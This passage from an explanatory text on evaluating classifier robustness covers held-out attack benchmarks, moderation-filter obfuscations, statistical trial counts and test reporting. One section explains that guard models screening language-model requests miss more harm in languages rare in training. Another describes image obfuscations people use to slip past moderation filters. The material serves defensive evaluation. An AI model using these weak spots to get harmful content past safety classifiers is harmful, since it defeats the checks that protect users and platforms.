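| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A banned visitor disguises his face while guards watch the entrance |
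| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or payload | A spammer writes an advertisement from scratch |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate has to show that match, but his viewers want the stream to evade detection, so they will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Some pirates film a television screen. A test that allowed only invisible changes would leave out nearly everything he might try.

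The class also determines what to calculate. Let $T$ be the set of changes the attacker may make. For someone like the pirate, who can't choose the item, the miss rate is the share of harmful items for which at least one change works:

$$m=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{t\in T}\mathbf{1}\{f(t(x))=\text{harmless}\}\;\Big|\;x\text{ harmful}\Big].$$

An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture onto a website, and doesn't care which one, can choose the picture $x$ as well as the change made to it. He succeeds if a single combination of the two works. Almost every real classifier has such a combination, so the useful measure is how much searching it takes to find one.

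A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so he should never do worse. When a model appears more robust against the stronger attacker, Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and take it as a sign that the evaluation was incomplete. For example, Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack had full access to the model but found fewer errors than ten random guesses. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found to be less robust than their designers had reported.

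### Holding variations back from the defender

If a defender trains on every variation in the test, the score measures only how well the model handles familiar variations. Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting several families of changes that preserve an input's content, leaving at least one family out of training, and measuring the model's errors on the held-out family. Time-ordered malware tests apply the same principle by training on earlier programs and testing on later ones.

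OpenAI published a method of this kind in August 2019. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) recommends testing a model on kinds of distortion it never trained on, over a wide range of strengths, and comparing it with a model that did train on them. The range matters because a model can resist a weak version of an attack and fail against a stronger one. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in the research paper of the same name, define a score for each attack $A$:

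$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the tested model's accuracy under the attack at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy the researchers could reach by training on that attack. If the tested model averages 20% and the models trained on the attack average 50%, the score is 40. A score near 100 doesn't mean the model is safe, since the models trained on the attack may also fail often.

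The overall score, mUAR, averages UAR over six attacks. One changes pixels while limiting the sum of all the changes, one warps the image, and one alters its compressed JPEG form. The other three add fog, snow and striped noise, respectively. The attacker uses the model's gradient to find the most damaging version of each. The table shows results for networks trained on 100 ImageNet categories, some of which were also trained on pixel perturbations.

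| Pixel perturbations used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | UAR, largest-change attack | mUAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Largest change up to 4 levels | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Largest change up to 32 levels | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Limit on the sum of squared changes | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Both kinds | 68.4 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the training limit from 4 levels to 32 improved the score against the attack used in training but lowered it against the other six. A defender who tested only the training attack would have picked the worse model. Training on both kinds of perturbation took twice as much computation as training on squared changes alone and added only 0.2 points to the best held-out score.

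Some training methods improved robustness without using any attacked examples. AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering ordinary accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0.

In a 2023 revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks and replaced the relative score with average accuracy under eight of them. A standard ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on unaltered ImageNet photographs and 1.6% under attack. Training on pixel perturbations raised accuracy under attack to as much as 13.9%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 56.1%. The best model, a version of DINOv2, averaged 27.7% under attack.

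Average accuracy across attacks measures robustness when each attacker uses their own method, but it overstates robustness when one attacker can choose among them. DINOv2 kept 46.2% accuracy when the attack laid coloured polygons over the picture but only 14.2% under the snow attack, so an attacker who could choose would reduce its accuracy to 14.2% or less. ConvNeXt-V2, another large network, averaged 19.2% across the attacks but scored zero under the JPEG attack.

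None of the eight attacks turns the object or moves the camera, so a defence that scores well may still fail on unusual poses. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to new attacks, notes that when a defence withstands one attack, researchers have little understanding of which others it will withstand.

### Obfuscations from content moderation

*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) measures robustness with 22 obfuscations, which are changes like those people make to get pictures past moderation filters. They include overlaid icons and text, swirls, colour patterns, and pictures placed inside other pictures. The researchers, many of whom worked at Google, say the obfuscations resemble ones they had seen people use against Google's own filters. They applied the obfuscations to ordinary ImageNet photographs and allowed at most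 2 of 50 examples of each to be unrecognisable to a person.

Defenders may train on 19 of the obfuscations but not on the other three. The model sorts images into 16 broad categories, such as dogs and birds. For the main score, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all three held-out obfuscations, which is like giving the attacker three tries.

The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the obfuscations in each group. The first two networks were trained on the 19 obfuscations, and the other two were trained on none of the 22.

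| Network | 19 training obfuscations | 3 held-out obfuscations | Right under all 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, trained on the 19 | 87.5 | 31.0 | 5.4 |
| ResNet200, trained on the 19 | 89.8 | 35.3 | 6.6 |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 50.9 | 41.3 | 8.4 |
| ViT-B8 | 88.0 | 82.5 | 61.9 |

Stimberg and colleagues chose the held-out obfuscations partly because they were hard, which could explain some of ResNet50's 56-point drop. The two networks that had trained on none of the obfuscations dropped only 6 and 10 points, a rough estimate of the effect of difficulty alone. Most of ResNet50's drop therefore probably comes from unfamiliarity.

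Adding an obfuscation to the training set sharply raised accuracy on the held-out obfuscations when it resembled one of them, and otherwise made little difference. ViT-B8, a transformer pretrained on a larger collection of photographs, did far better than either specially trained network. A platform might therefore gain more from a stronger general model than from training on more known obfuscations, although ViT-B8 still misclassified 38% of images under at least one of the three held-out obfuscations.

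Training on pixel perturbations reduced robustness to Stimberg and colleagues' obfuscations, although it had improved scores on Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. This may be because Kaufmann and colleagues computed their changes against each model within a size limit, much as a pixel attack does, while Stimberg and colleagues made drastic changes without using the model. Which defence scores best therefore depends on which changes testers keep out of training and use for the test, and they should choose changes that their own attackers could make.

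### Languages that are rare in training

Companies that offer language models often screen requests and answers with a separate classifier, called a guard model, which is trained mostly on English data. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025), most guard models have had no explicit multilingual training, which limits their performance. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) also reports that performance often drops outside English.

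Developers list many more languages for newer guard models. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes a model for 17 languages, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) mentions Qwen3Guard, which is reported to cover 119. A model can still have a much higher miss rate in a listed language than in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also notes that language models used as judges in 28 languages had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as subtle bias.

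*CREST* (2025) comes close to a held-out design. It grouped 100 languages into clusters, trained a classifier on safety examples in 13 widely used languages, and relied on similarity within each cluster to cover the other 87. The safety training did not include those 87 languages, but the underlying model had already encountered them in multilingual text.

The gap between a classifier's performance in two languages is hard to measure. If testers translate the same English prompts into every language, they can compare miss rates directly. But much of the multilingual training data is also machine-translated English, so the test may resemble the training data more than it resembles what speakers of the language write. Prompts written by native speakers avoid this problem but usually have no exact counterpart in English, so a higher miss rate may only mean that the prompts were harder. LinguaSafe,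 a benchmark in 12 languages, combines both kinds of prompt, but native speakers wrote only a fraction of them.

### How many trials a guarantee needs

Held-out tests cover a few variations that somebody thought of. A defender might prefer to test every orientation of a weapon and show that the miss rate is low in all of them. For a single orientation, suppose the true miss rate is $p$ and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that remains plausible with 95% confidence:

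$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a classifier has no misses in 300 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%. One miss raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing at the same confidence level that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

Dividing each of the three orientation angles into ten-degree bands gives $36\times36\times18=23{,}328$ cells, since two of the angles run through a full circle and the third through half of one. At 300 trials per cell, the test requires about seven million trials. These cells vary in size, and using equal-sized ones would reduce their number to about 15,000, which would still require about 4.5 million trials.

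Liang and colleagues took roughly 34 X-ray images of packed bags an hour. At that rate, seven million images would take about 100 years of full-time work. If rendering and classifying each image took a hundredth of a second instead, the whole test would finish in under 20 hours, but it would measure the miss rate on synthetic images.

Even seven million trials would not quite support the claim that *every* cell has a miss rate below 1%. If the true rate were 1% everywhere, about one cell in 20, or more than 1,100 cells, would show no misses by chance. Reaching 95% confidence for all the cells together requires about 1,300 trials per cell without a miss, or 30 million in total.

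The calculation also assumes that the 300 trials in a cell are independent draws, with different weapons and different bags. Three hundred scans of one pistol in one bag are closer to a single trial. Even with independent draws, the result applies only to the mix of weapons and bags that the testers drew from, and an attacker can choose an unusual pistol or pack it behind a laptop. Testing just ten types of other bag contents separately would require ten times as many trials.

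### Searching for failures

If the aim is to find failures and not to prove that they are rare, a tester can use far fewer trials by letting earlier results guide later ones. For one weapon in one bag, he might proceed as follows:

1. Test one orientation every 30 degrees, which takes $12\times12\times6=864$ pictures.
2. Pick the 20 orientations where the detector was least confident that it saw a weapon.
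3. Test the 26 neighbours of each at ten-degree spacing, for another 520 pictures.
4. Repeat step 3 around any neighbour with even lower confidence.

The first three steps take 1,384 pictures, about 6% of the number needed to test every cell once. Madan and colleagues' search over camera settings also moved towards settings that gave low confidence.

The search is efficient only if the detector's confidence falls gradually as the orientation approaches a failure. It will miss a failure confined to a narrow range of orientations if the detector is confident and correct at all the surrounding ones. Engstrom and colleagues found that failures on rotated images can be scattered in this way.

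A search that finds no failures therefore can't show that none remain. It also doesn't support a confidence limit like the one above, because the tester didn't draw the trials at random. Many of the 18 defences that Gilmer and colleagues mention passed their designers' tests because those searches were too weak. Searching longer and with several different methods makes a result of no failures more convincing, but only a certificate can rule out every failure in a range.

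A search doesn't measure the detector's miss rate in ordinary use, because it deliberately looks for failures. If 50 of the 1,384 pictures fool the detector, that doesn't mean it will miss 3.6% of weapons in practice. Testers should use the search to find weak orientations, then estimate the miss rate for each one by running new random trials on bags packed with weapons in that orientation.

### What a test report should state

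The table shows what a report on a weapon detector might contain. The entries are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate | The detector missed 2% of weapons at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary bags |
| Worst group | It missed 38% of pistols pointing at the X-ray source (300 new trials, 95% interval 33% to 44%) |
| Search budget | Testers tried up to 2,000 orientations per weapon, and the last 500 still revealed new failures |
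| Held-out variations | It missed 12% of weapons from four models that were absent from training |
| Attacks adapted to the defence | Testers who saw its scores and could repack a bag 20 times got 55% of weapons through |

The false-positive rate has to be held constant because any detector can miss fewer threats by flagging more bags. If the system abstains on some bags and sends them to a hand search, those bags should be counted as flagged. Otherwise a detector could achieve a miss rate of zero by abstaining on every bag.

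The groups that look worst need new trials to separate real weaknesses from chance, because miss rates measured on small groups vary widely. Suppose testers try 30 weapons in each of 100 orientations, and the true miss rate is 5% in all of them. About four times in five, at least one orientation will show five or more misses, a measured miss rate of at least about 17%. For a guard model, the groups would include languages, each with its own miss rate.

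Reporting the search budget, or the number of inputs tried, lets readers compare results. A model that withstands 10 tries may fail within 1,000, so surviving a million is stronger evidence of robustness. Evaluators should also report whether the search was still finding new failures when it stopped, since that suggests a longer search would find more.

When testers search for inputs that evade the classifier, they have to attack the complete system, including any abstention rule, out-of-distribution detector or vote over several views. They also need to search again whenever the designers change the system in response to the results.
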